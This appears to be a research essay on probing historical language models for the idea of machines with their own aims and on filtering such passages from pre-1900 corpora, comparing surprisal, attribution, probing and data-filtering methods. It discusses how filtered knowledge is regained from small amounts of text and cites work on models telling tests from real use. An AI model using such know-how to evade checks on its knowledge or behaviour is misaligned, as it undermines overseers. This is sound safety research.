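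The Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, while the initials of Stalin's secret police scored 8.17. Butler expressed his ideas almost entirely in ordinary words, so an average over a whole sentence could easily miss them. The tester should score only the word where the idea appears, such as the verb after "machine".

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu 2026) shows that surprisal is easy to misread. Liu trained a model on classical Chinese books selected as older than 1840, then scored it on court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model, its surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in whether the corpus included an extra 2.7% of text, mostly later court records. The extra text cut the rise from 33% to 16%, and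 the two models' scores diverged only from the 1820s, when the added records begin. So the score depended on how much of the annals' source material was in a model's training corpus, and it didn't identify a cutoff year. It also didn't reveal some later text that Liu knew was still in the corpus.

A single specific prompt worked better. An earlier version of Liu's model had far more late text in its corpus. Given the emperors' reign names in order up to the one current in 1840, it ranked the first character of the next name as the most likely, while the cleaned model ranked that character 203rd. A tester could try something similar for Butler by giving a model the prompt "In the course of ages the machines will become our" and comparing the probabilities of "masters" and "servants".

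Liu's pair of smaller models also suggests that the best control is a second historical model trained on a corpus without the passages about machines. A modern model told to write like a Victorian is no substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, it would only be playing a role. A modern model is useful as the opposite control because it certainly has the concept. Levine and colleagues trained a suitable one, a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation but trained on text from the web.

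How quickly a model's surprisal at phrases like "The machine wished" falls over the course of a story is more informative than how high it starts. High initial surprisal wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept, since machines with wishes are rare in any corpus. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) gave modern models stories in which an object behaves like a person. In one, a diamond likes eating erasers and singing songs. After stories like this, "foolish" had lower surprisal than "valuable" as a description of the diamond, while without the story "valuable" had lower surprisal. Larger models adapted more fully, and in one experiment only the largest adapted as completely as people had in an earlier study of brain responses.

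The same approach could work for machines. The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the surprisal, in bits, of the verb in a sentence such as "The machine wished" or "The clerk wished". In the rows marked "after a story", the model first reads a paragraph about a machine that plots against its owner, or the same paragraph with a clerk in place of the machine. The paragraph contains neither verb.

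| Model | Machine wished | Clerk wished | Machine stopped | Clerk stopped | Extra surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, no story | 14 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Historical, after a story | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Modern, no story | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Modern, after a story | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The last column is the gap between machine and clerk for "wished" minus the same gap for "stopped". In the first row that is (14 − 8) − (6 − 7) = 7 bits. Subtracting the second gap removes any general difference in how the model treats the two nouns. A result of 7 bits means that the probability of "wished" relative to "stopped" is 128 times lower for the machine than for the clerk.

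In this example, the extra surprisal starts out higher in the historical model than in the modern one, but the story reduces it by 4 bits in both. That would suggest that the historical model has the concept but assigns such machines a lower probability. If its extra surprisal had stayed at 7 bits, the tester would need to check whether it adapts to a fox that plots against a farmer, because a model that can't follow a fable is too weak for this test.

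Hanna and colleagues warn that a model could pass without treating the object as alive. It might be copying earlier words or following the story's general tone, and other researchers have built a simple model that can do this while ignoring the object. To check, the tester could rewrite the paragraph so that the owner does the plotting and the machine just stands there. If the machine's wish is just as likely after this version, the model is only following the tone.

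### Filling in a hidden word

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues hid the word for a machine in Victorian sentences and checked whether a model's most likely replacements were living things. A tester could instead keep the sentences fixed and compare models. Historical models usually predict from left to right, so the tester would put "man", "machine" and "shovel" in the blank in turn and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences.

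Having a model fill in a missing word works better for sorting sentences than for testing models. A model never exposed to the idea of a living machine would confidently put "man" in the gap in Disraeli's question about whether a machine lives, but so would a model trained thoroughly on *Erewhon*. Comparing "machine" with "shovel" is more useful, because a model that has been exposed to the idea should favour "machine" by more than the ordinary frequency of the two words explains.

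In a second experiment, Hanna and colleagues left the object visible. They wrote 10,000 openings such as "The chair spoke and began to" and compared the model's next-word probabilities with those after "The man began to" and "The chair began to". A single verb could move the predictions towards those for a person. After "The kilt commented and started to", the likeliest next word was "walk", and "laugh" was in the top five. But after "The telephone sighed and began to", the likeliest word was still "ring".

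A version of this test for old machines might use the prompt "The engine pondered and began to", with a chair in place of the engine as the control. If the model's continuations treat the chair as alive just as often as the engine, the model has learned only that anything that ponders is alive, which it could learn from fables. A stronger effect for the engine than for the chair would be better evidence that the model associates machines with thought.

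Even a clear result would be more about life than agency, because a living thing, such as a horse, need not have plans to replace its owner. When a Victorian writer used "machine" to belittle someone, the most likely replacements from Coll Ardanuy and colleagues' pre-1850 model included "soldier", "horse" and "slave", all living things that usually serve someone else's purposes.

### Asking who wrote a passage

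An attribution test would measure more directly whether a model treats a machine as the likely author of a text, which is what worries Hubinger and colleagues. The tester gives a base model an unsigned passage followed by "The author of the foregoing is", and reads off the probabilities of answers such as "a clergyman", "a lady" and "a machine". The passages range from a schoolboy's essay to reasoning that nobody of the period could have produced. The tester then checks whether "a machine" becomes more probable as the passages get more impressive.

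The tester needs to read each author's probability directly from the model, because sampled answers would almost never include an author with a probability of one in a million (about 20 bits of surprisal).

The test needs three controls. First, a strange passage might make every strange author more likely, including "a machine", so the tester should also track "a madman" and "an angel". Second, the model must be able to judge quality, or it might mistake a correct proof of an unknown theorem for a printer's error. The tester can check this by seeing whether better passages make "a professor" more likely relative to "a schoolboy". Third, the test should include a case where "a machine" is the right answer. In 1857 a London publisher issued a book of mathematical tables that a Swedish calculating engine had worked out and moulded for printing. A model with a later cutoff might reasonably attribute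 an error-free page of figures to a machine, which would show that the method can detect such an attribution.

Famous passages would spoil the test because the model might recognise them, so unpublished letters would be safer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that leading models can often tell who wrote an unsigned text, especially if the author's writing was in their training data. A historical model that recognised a page of Darwin would answer "Darwin", however brilliant the page.

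The wording of the question could also hide the result. *Represented but misread* describes a pilot in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short German chat messages that they had written themselves. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The tester should therefore try several prompt endings, such as a title page or a librarian's note, before drawing conclusions from a flat result.

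### Learning from a few examples

Talkie's attempts at programming show that a prompt can supply a concept the training text left out. Apart from anything that leaked, Talkie's corpus contained no programming languages. Levine and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, giving each model 100 tries at each problem with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. In one success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The edit was small, but Talkie had to change the right character, and Levine and colleagues think this suggests a grasp of inverse functions.

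A tester could check for the concept of artificial agency by counting how many examples a model needs to learn it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar method in 1885, when he measured what he still remembered of a forgotten list by how much faster he learned it the second time. The tester could give the model one, two, four or eight short descriptions of machines that pursue their own ends and ask it to write a new one. Repeating the test with disloyal servants would show how quickly the model learns a familiar idea, and repeating it with something arbitrary, such as rivers that keep secrets only on Tuesdays, would show how quickly it learns an idea it has never encountered. If the model needs about as few examples for the machines as for the disloyal servants, it probably had the concept already.

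This test gets less informative as models improve, because a very capable model might need only one example of anything, including the rivers. The test can also be misleading for weak models, which might produce a passable new description by changing a word or two in an old one, as Talkie did with the cipher.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A tester could train one to distinguish people who act for their own reasons, such as clerks, from tools, such as spades, then apply it to sentences about Moxon's automaton and an ordinary steam pump. If the probe groups the automaton with the clerks and the pump with the spades, the model represents the automaton as something like an agent.

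The main advantage of a probe is that it doesn't depend on the model's ability to answer questions. *Represented but misread* also tested whether models could tell true statements from false ones when some contained a "not". Probes identified the right answer almost every time in every model, but several base models failed to use that information when they answered. Historical base models are particularly bad at answering questions, so a probe might find a concept that didn't show up in any of the conversations.

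A probe might also find a concept that isn't there. In the same study's authorship test, simple classifiers based on short sequences of words separated human from AI texts without looking inside any model. So a probe may succeed by detecting particular words, such as "strangled" in the passage about Moxon's automaton. The obvious control is to run a word-based classifier on the same sentences and see whether the probe does better.

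A model may represent a distinction internally without using it to predict text. A tester can check by steering, which means artificially strengthening the corresponding internal pattern while the model writes. If strengthening the "agent" pattern makes a steam pump in a story start to scheme, the model uses the distinction. If the pump still behaves like an ordinary machine, the distinction may have no effect on the model's predictions.

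### Asking the model what it is

*Me, Myself, and AI* introduces the Situational Awareness Dataset, more than 13,000 questions in seven categories that test a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. For example, a model has to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. All 16 models tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. Chat models did better on this dataset than the base models they came from, but not on general knowledge tests, so post-training seems to teach models something specific about being an AI assistant.

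Most of these questions would be useless for a historical model because they assume knowledge of AI companies and software. The test of whether a model recognises its own writing could be adapted. A tester could show the model two endings to a letter, one its own and one by a Victorian, and ask which it wrote. The model might just choose the ending it finds less surprising, so a third ending, by a different historical model, would be a useful control.

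Questions about the model's nature also need a control. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, in nine evaluations, modern models' descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the descriptions more flattering but no more specific to the model. A tester should therefore ask a historical model the same questions about itself and about "a gentleman of the year 1900". If the answers match, the self-description is a generic description of a gentleman.

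Self-identification is the weakest of these tests for the concept itself, for the same reason that Talkie's claim to be human proved so little.

### Which features each test covers

The tests cover different parts of artificial agency. The table uses the six features listed at the start: moving, calculating or reasoning, conversing, having aims, surpassing or displacing people, and writing text that could pass for a person's.

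| Test | Features it covers best | What researchers have run | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched surprisal | All six, with a suitable verb for each | Historical models on dated events and new vocabulary; modern models on objects that act alive | Machines with aims, in a historical model |
| Hidden or next word | Moving, conversing and having aims, though it mixes them with being alive | Victorian machine sentences, to sort the sentences; modern models on talking objects | Comparing historical models with each other |
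| Attribution | Writing, and surpassing people when the passage is too good for a person | Modern models on human and AI texts | Passages of rising quality, in a historical base model |
| Few examples | Whichever features the examples describe | Python problems, in historical models | Counting examples of machines with aims |
| Internal probes | Reasoning and having aims | Authorship and truth, in modern models | Agents and tools, in a historical model |
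| Self-identification | Conversing and writing, as applied to the model itself | Modern models; informal questions to Talkie | A version in period language |

Matched surprisal and attribution look like the best tests to start with. Together they cover having aims and writing, the combination that matters most for safety. Both need only the probabilities from a base model. Talkie's base version and its modern twin are public, so most of the work would be writing several hundred good sentences and finding the letters.

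## Removing passages about artificial beings from old text

If tests showed that a historical model had the concept of artificial agency, its builder could try removing passages about artificial beings from the corpus and training again. Developers already filter modern corpora to stop models learning about weapons, and Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI. Old text is harder to filter because nobody has a list of the relevant passages and few of them use distinctive words.

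### Deciding what counts

The builder first has to decide which passages to remove. Self-moving and calculating machines are common in nineteenth-century text but matter little for safety, and a filter aimed at them would remove most writing about clocks, looms and steam engines. A narrower filter would target passages in which a made thing has aims of its own, displaces people, or converses or writes as a person would. The builder would still have to decide whether golems count, and whether to remove passages that mention a thinking machine only to say that it's impossible, as Descartes does.

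The next step is to collect seed passages, which are examples the filter can generalise from. To filter out biology that might help someone make a weapon, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had 24,453 relevant research papers from an existing dataset. The builder of a historical model might find only a few hundred passages. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that a filter trained on research papers would miss the same knowledge in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The builder could also have a model rewrite Butler's argument as a sermon or a comic poem, as long as the rewritten versions never entered the corpus. The filter also needs examples of passages to keep, especially sentences that call a person a mere machine.

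### Why keywords aren't enough

O'Brien and colleagues began with a keyword search, which takes little compute. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, and kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled examples were in the risky papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "paratope". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In tests it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but about half of what it flagged was harmless.

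Virologists use words that hardly anyone else does, whereas Butler wrote about machines in common words. If a builder applied the 40% rule to old text, "machine", "engine" and "automaton" would all fail it, and the list would contain mostly names like "Erewhon" and "Hadaly".

The ordinary words also have too many other meanings. An "engine" in early texts can be a trick, a weapon or an instrument of torture. A "machine" can be a stagecoach or a hut on wheels for sea bathers. In American newspapers it is often a party organisation, so a corpus with many of these newspapers would have many sentences in which a machine wants or plots something. "Robot" is a good keyword for the 1920s, but in nineteenth-century English it meant the unpaid labour that peasants in the Habsburg empire owed their landlords. Requiring two words together, such as "machine" near "will", would still catch complaints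 that a soldier is a mere machine without a will of his own.

Keyword searches also miss passages that contain no words about machines, such as those on Butler's potato and Shelley's creature. Scanning errors hide other passages. In books from before about 1800, software often reads the long s as an f, which turns "self-moving" into "felf-moving".

The builder of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, has used keywords to filter old text, but to catch modern documents with the wrong date rather than to remove passages about artificial beings. The filter looks for physics from after 1900. It rejects any document that contains a word like "photon" or "transistor", or at least five references to years after 1900. It also rejects documents that combine three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". One of these terms alone does not show that a document is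 modern, because Victorian lawyers wrote about the quantum of damages and Victorian physicists about the radiation of heat.

This works because nobody wrote about transistors in 1890. A similar list with "cybernetics" and "electronic brain" would work well for finding modern introductions to *Erewhon*, but not *Erewhon* itself. The rule about years could also remove genuinely old fiction about the future. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) is set in the year 2000 and could easily mention five later dates.

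### Fifty missed passages

Since keywords alone aren't enough, the builder would train a classifier on the seeds and counterexamples and have it score every passage. Suppose the corpus has 100 million passages of about 200 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens, and 1,000 of them are relevant passages. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the relevant passages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These error rates are optimistic, given how much trouble classifiers had with Victorian sentences about living machines.

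The classifier would find 950 of the relevant passages and miss 50. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged passages would be relevant. The builder could catch more relevant passages by lowering the score needed to flag one, but this would also flag more harmless passages. The table shows how the trade-off might look.

| Relevant passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Relevant passages left | Harmless passages lost | Share of corpus lost |
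|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 1 million | 1% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1 | 10 million | 10% |

Losing 0.1% of the corpus would hardly affect the model, although most of the lost text would be about engineering, physiology and the philosophy of mind. The losses are also easy to reduce by checking the flagged passages. One person spending a minute on each could finish in about ten months, and a modern language model could do it much faster. But this would not find the 50 passages that the classifier missed.

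Those 50 remaining passages could still teach the model a good deal. If learning rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, roughly as Gaber and colleagues found for single facts, cutting the relevant passages from 1,000 to 50 would remove 95% of the text but only about 43% of the learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they tried to stop a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish from learning Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

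The missed passages wouldn't be a random sample either. A classifier that misses the potato argument in one scan of *Erewhon* will probably miss it in the other scans, so all 50 missed passages could be copies of the same good argument.

On the other hand, 50 passages may be too few to teach a model anything, especially if they are all different, since they could fall below a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found. Even so, if the aim is to remove the concept, it makes sense to accept many more false alarms to get fewer misses. O'Brien and colleagues did this by setting their classifier to flag a document at a score of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the obvious 0.5.

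### Sentences, passages or whole works

Removing the whole of any book that contains a flagged passage would be a disaster with this classifier. A book of 100,000 tokens has 500 passages. If each harmless passage has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the book is about 39%, so the builder would throw away roughly two-fifths of the library. (False alarms would cluster in certain books, which would make the real figure lower, but still far too high.)

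Evidence from modern text also favours smaller cuts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that would learn biology but not medicine. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. In one version of word-level removal, the model is not trained to predict the flagged words but can still read them as context. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaces them.

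They measured the result by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. When whole documents were removed, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the computing. The stricter removal of words and phrases lowered that to less than a seven-thousandth. Removing words and phrases could also reduce medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, with less loss of biology knowledge.

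Relevant text often turns up in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. A model could similarly pick up the idea of thinking machines from a remark in the middle of a sermon.

Removing smaller pieces of text requires more detailed labels, but this may not be a serious obstacle. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only a slightly worse filter than one trained on labels for individual words. Wrong labels did more harm. When they switched some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though a more aggressive threshold could partly make up for this in larger models.

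Removing a passage from a book can leave clues to what is missing. If the builder removed only *The Book of the Machines* from *Erewhon*, the novel would still describe how the authorities take away the narrator's watch and show him a museum of broken machinery. A model might infer that the country had some reason to fear machines. Removing the whole book would be safer for *Erewhon* and a few other novels, and the list is short enough that a person could decide each case.

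### Checking what remains

Reading a random sample of the passages the filter kept is unlikely to show whether it missed any relevant ones. With 50 relevant passages left among almost 100 million, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one.

A better method is to hold back some seed passages while building the filter, then see how many of them it catches. If it caught 95 out of 100, its true rate would probably be between 89% and 98%, so between about 20 and 110 of the 1,000 relevant passages would be left. The builder could also plant rewritten passages in the corpus, some with scanning errors, and remove them afterwards. Reading the passages that scored just below the threshold would help too.

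All these checks are better at finding the kinds of passage that somebody already has in mind. Mitchell's story about Baron Savitch lay unsigned in an old newspaper until 1973, so a filter built in 1970 would have had no seed example like it. There may well be other such stories that nobody has found yet.

Builders can also be wrong about something much simpler, the date of their text. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes one version of GPT-1900, the standard version's training text includes some data from after 1900. The builder trained a separate base model on pre-1900 text alone. A builder therefore shouldn't assume that a filter has removed every passage like Butler's.

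The final check is to run the surprisal and attribution tests on two models, one trained on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus.

### Whether filtering removes the idea

The best evidence that filtering works comes from removing text about risky biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Accuracy on one test of risky biology fell from 36% to 24%, about the score expected from guessing, while the average on general tests fell by only half a percentage point. The filtered models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology much better than models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after pretraining. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues,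 2025) reports a smaller effect from filtering weapons information at Anthropic. The filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to the score expected from guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.

There are two reasons to expect less from a filter for artificial minds. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use risky information when it was in the prompt, so a user could introduce the idea of a thinking machine by mentioning one. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The concept of a machine with its own aims falls between a general tendency and a precise fact like the name of a gene, and its parts appear throughout the corpus.

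In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show that a small amount of text can undo the effect of a filter. They removed the most medical 20% of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered model on that kind of text. Butler's *Erewhon* is slightly longer than that. This comparison overstates the novel's likely effect, because the model received the medical tokens all at once after pretraining and the researchers chose the settings that worked fastest. But the result suggests that a filtered model may already have learned most of what it needs to grasp an idea before it sees the first example.

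Glarou and Jaggi's solution is to train the model to make some of the removed documents less probable. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps, and the model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, twenty times as many. A builder could do this with Butler, which would directly lower the probability of text about scheming machines. But it means training on passages the corpus was supposed to exclude, and a model that avoids writing about such machines might still represent them internally.

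Shilov and colleagues describe a method that works better when the labels miss some passages. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, let the labelled passages change only that part, and delete it after training. Unlabelled passages on the subject also tend to change mostly the reserved part. In one run, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as it normally would from 965,000 tokens. However, the largest model they tried had 254 million parameters, and the subject they removed from it, biology, made up 3.7% of the text. A thousand passages about artificial minds might be too few for the reserved part to learn the subject.

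### Descartes, Babbage, Huxley and Butler

The case for removing these four is that they state the main arguments most clearly and that their relevant passages are very short. Without them, a model of moderate ability might never put the arguments together.

The loss depends on how much other text is removed with these passages. Removing the whole *Discourse on Method* would take out "I think, therefore I am", and removing all of Huxley's lecture on automata would take out its descriptions of experiments on the nervous systems of frogs. If the builder removed everything by these writers, the loss would include Huxley's other writing, which is a large part of Victorian biology. It would also include Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), an important book about how factories work, and Butler's 1898 translation of the *Iliad*.

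Removing only the passages would remove much less text, but the ideas would remain in other writers' replies. The American psychologist William James criticized Huxley's theory in "Are We Automata?" (1879) and in a chapter of his *Principles of Psychology* (1890). A model could learn the theory from James's criticism, so a thorough builder would have to remove that too, and then the replies to James.

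Removing Descartes's passage on conversation or Lovelace's on originality could make the model less safe, because both give a predictor reasons to attribute good writing to people. Producing a model without the concept of artificial minds does require removing them. But it matters more for safety that the model doesn't expect machine authors, and for that purpose the passages should probably stay.

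The model might also rebuild the idea from the biology, logic and engineering that remain. A builder could cut these subjects too, but the one similar test had discouraging results. Shilov and colleagues compared removing only biology from Wikipedia with also removing medicine, chemistry and the environment. The wider cut reduced the model's knowledge of biology further, but it disproportionately damaged its knowledge of the related subjects. When they retrained the models on biology, the one with the wider cut needed only about 8% more text to catch up with an unfiltered model.

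Removing Butler's passages on machines and the stories by Eliot, Mitchell and Bierce seems reasonable, since it would take almost nothing useful out of the training text and would make a useful experiment. Removing Descartes, Babbage and Huxley looks like a mistake. Their work is more valuable as training text, much of what they say about machines either denies that machines can have minds or describes calculation, and a model capable enough to be dangerous probably wouldn't need them.

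### Filtering or an earlier cutoff

A builder could also remove Butler's writing about machines by ending the corpus in 1862. This needs no classifier, and it removes everything written after that year, including reviews, parodies and forgotten newspaper stories that nobody would think to search for. The exceptions are misdated documents and other leaks.

But an earlier cutoff also removes everything else from those years. Even in the last row of the table, false alarms remove only 10% of the corpus, while moving a cutoff by a few years can remove more. mhla's *GPT-1905* describes a companion to GPT-1900 trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, compared with 22 billion for the standard GPT-1900. The two corpora may differ in more than their dates, so the five years probably don't account for the whole gap.

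An earlier cutoff also can't remove text written before it. A corpus that ends in 1862 still contains Frankenstein's creature, Lovelace's notes and Descartes's conversing machine, and removing them would still take a filter. A cutoff is better for ideas that spread widely after a known date, as robots did in the 1920s, while a filter is better for removing a few old passages from a corpus that is otherwise worth keeping.

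## What each cutoff date removes and what it costs in training text

A cutoff in 1862 would remove Butler without a classifier, but it would also remove most of a corpus like Talkie's. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much text there is from each period and how much a model gains from having more.

### How much text existing models use

The table lists the main historical models, with a modern one for comparison. The last column divides the tokens by the parameters.

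| Model | Dates of its text | Tokens in corpus | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 2.9 billion | 0.34 billion | 9 |
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | about 22 billion | 1.2 billion | 18 |
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 22 billion | 3.3 billion | 7 |
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | 40 billion | 3.3 billion | 12 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion | 7 |
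| Ranke-4B | up to 1913–1946, by version | 80 billion | 4 billion | 20 |
| Talkie | before 1931 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 0.35 billion | 19 |
| Lüshi-1840 (classical Chinese) | before 1840 | 1.2 billion | 0.98 billion | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | up to 2025 | 36 trillion | 4 billion | 9,000 |

The TimeCapsule figure is an estimate. Popular Science reports that its corpus is 90 gigabytes, or about 22 billion tokens at four bytes each. The companies behind the leading models rarely say how much text they train on, so the comparison here uses Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3's corpus is about 140 times the size of Talkie's.

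Talkie still seems to be the largest historical model. Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. In May, the Talkie page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed only the two versions of Talkie and the modern twin, and no larger one appears to have come out since.

### Text that nobody has trained on yet

These corpora are much smaller than the surviving body of old text. The main source for TypewriterLM, and one of several for Talkie, is a collection of 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard's library. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, put it at 242 billion tokens, or 217 billion after cleaning. Keeping only the English text would discard about half of it. Luo and colleagues kept about 53 billion tokens after selecting English text and applying their date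 limits and filters.

Filtering can matter as much as the cutoff date. The British Library volumes that Coll Ardanuy and colleagues searched for machines described as alive hold about 4.9 billion tokens. Willison reports that Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 of the library's books, totalling 2.9 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues also used the library's digitised books, which supplied only 0.9 billion tokens of their final corpus. The three projects used different dates and different rules for removing bad scans, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a builder's choices can greatly reduce the amount of text taken from one library.

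Newspapers are probably the largest untapped source in English. For *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues processed 1.47 million Boston Public Library pages printed between 1795 and 1930, and got 16.3 billion tokens, or about 11,000 per page. They describe this as a step towards tens of millions of pages. At the same rate, every ten million pages would add about 110 billion tokens. The quality may be lower than that of books, though. Their software split the pages into 83 million pieces, nearly three-fifths of which were advertisements.

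Levine and colleagues estimate that they could expand Talkie's corpus to well over a trillion tokens. A trillion seems plausible, since the Ranke-4B team has described a collection of about 600 billion tokens of dated text, although it trained each of its models on only 80 billion.

Corpora in other languages have less room to grow. Kocur searched the Internet Archive for Polish text from 1800 to 1918 until there was nothing left to find, so a larger corpus would need text from other libraries. The Polish National Library has the best newspapers of the period, and by November 2026 it had made the text of its out-of-copyright scans available without a login. Liu started with 14,934 classical Chinese books containing 1.51 billion characters and kept 1.28 billion.

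Adding text to make up for an earlier cutoff can also add more text about machines. Mitchell's story about Baron Savitch appeared in a newspaper, so adding millions of newspaper pages could bring in similar stories that a corpus of books would have left out. Adding French and German to an English corpus that ends in 1800 would add a lot of text, including La Mettrie and Leibniz in the original.

### What a model gains from more text

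In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a rule of thumb for how large a model a corpus can support. With a fixed budget for computing, a builder can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and they found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For a corpus of *D* tokens, the rule therefore gives a model with *D*/20 parameters, and training it takes about

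6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*² operations.

Halving the corpus halves the model's size and quarters the amount of computing a builder can usefully apply. Talkie, Ranke-4B and the largest Polish model all follow this rule closely.

Builders of modern models now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The rule gives the best use of a fixed amount of computing, but more text can still help beyond that ratio, so a small corpus can hurt a historical model more than the rule suggests.

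Training on the same text several times can partly make up for a small corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes helped less and less. If four passes count as four times the text, the 20-token rule allows a model four times as large. Luo and colleagues made two and a half passes, which brought TypewriterLM up to 19 tokens per parameter. Liu made nearly five passes but reached only about 6. In Kocur's experiments, making the model larger helped about twice as much as a second pass over the data.

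Each pass also repeats the passages about machines. The middle estimate for *Erewhon* was 320 documents, so four passes would give a model 1,280 exposures. Removing a passage therefore matters more when the corpus is small and the builder trains on it more than once.

Another option is synthetic text. Evans suggested having a language model paraphrase and rearrange old documents, so that a later model could train on the same content in many forms. A modern model might add modern ideas, so Evans proposed training a weak model on clean text from 1900, using it to write the paraphrases, and then training a better model on the original text and the paraphrases. This adds no new facts, and the weak model's mistakes would go into the corpus. It could also make the later model better able to use Butler's argument, because models seem to learn an idea better from varied statements than from exact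 copies. A builder could leave the passages about machines out of the paraphrasing, which would reduce their share of the training text without deleting anything.

### Bad scans

Improving the transcription of old text may help more than adding another decade of it. In one scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned "everything" into "everytliinff". In Levine and colleagues' tests, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from human transcriptions, but simple rules for cleaning up common errors raised this to about 70%.

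If a token of cleaned text is worth roughly 0.7 of a token transcribed by a person, and all of Talkie's 260 billion tokens had been cleaned this way, they would be worth about 180 billion transcribed tokens. Perfect transcription would then add the equivalent of about 80 billion tokens without changing the cutoff.

Transcribing everything again is expensive but feasible. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimated that transcribing their 16 billion tokens with leading commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. They instead ran a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors of their own for a fraction of that price. This model could restore missing letters in a damaged advertisement for storage rooms, where conventional software produced nonsense. But they warn that filling in letters this way can also introduce mistakes.

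Kocur corrected a sample of the Polish corpus by hand and found that 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct. Where the text was legible, only 0.68% of characters were wrong.

### Lost ability and lost knowledge

An early cutoff weakens a model's general abilities, such as following an argument or doing arithmetic, because it leaves less text to learn from. It also removes information about everything that happened later. More old text or better scans could improve these abilities, but only later text or a user's prompt can supply the missing information.

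Talkie did worse on average than its modern twin in standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense from the point of view of 1930 cut the gap roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap.

Luo and colleagues went further by changing the questions. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a description, usually of an everyday activity. They kept only questions on subjects that would have been familiar before 1800, such as cooking and fishing. Then they had Claude rewrite some of those in an older style, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25%.

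| Model | Original questions | Familiar subjects only | Rewritten in an older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
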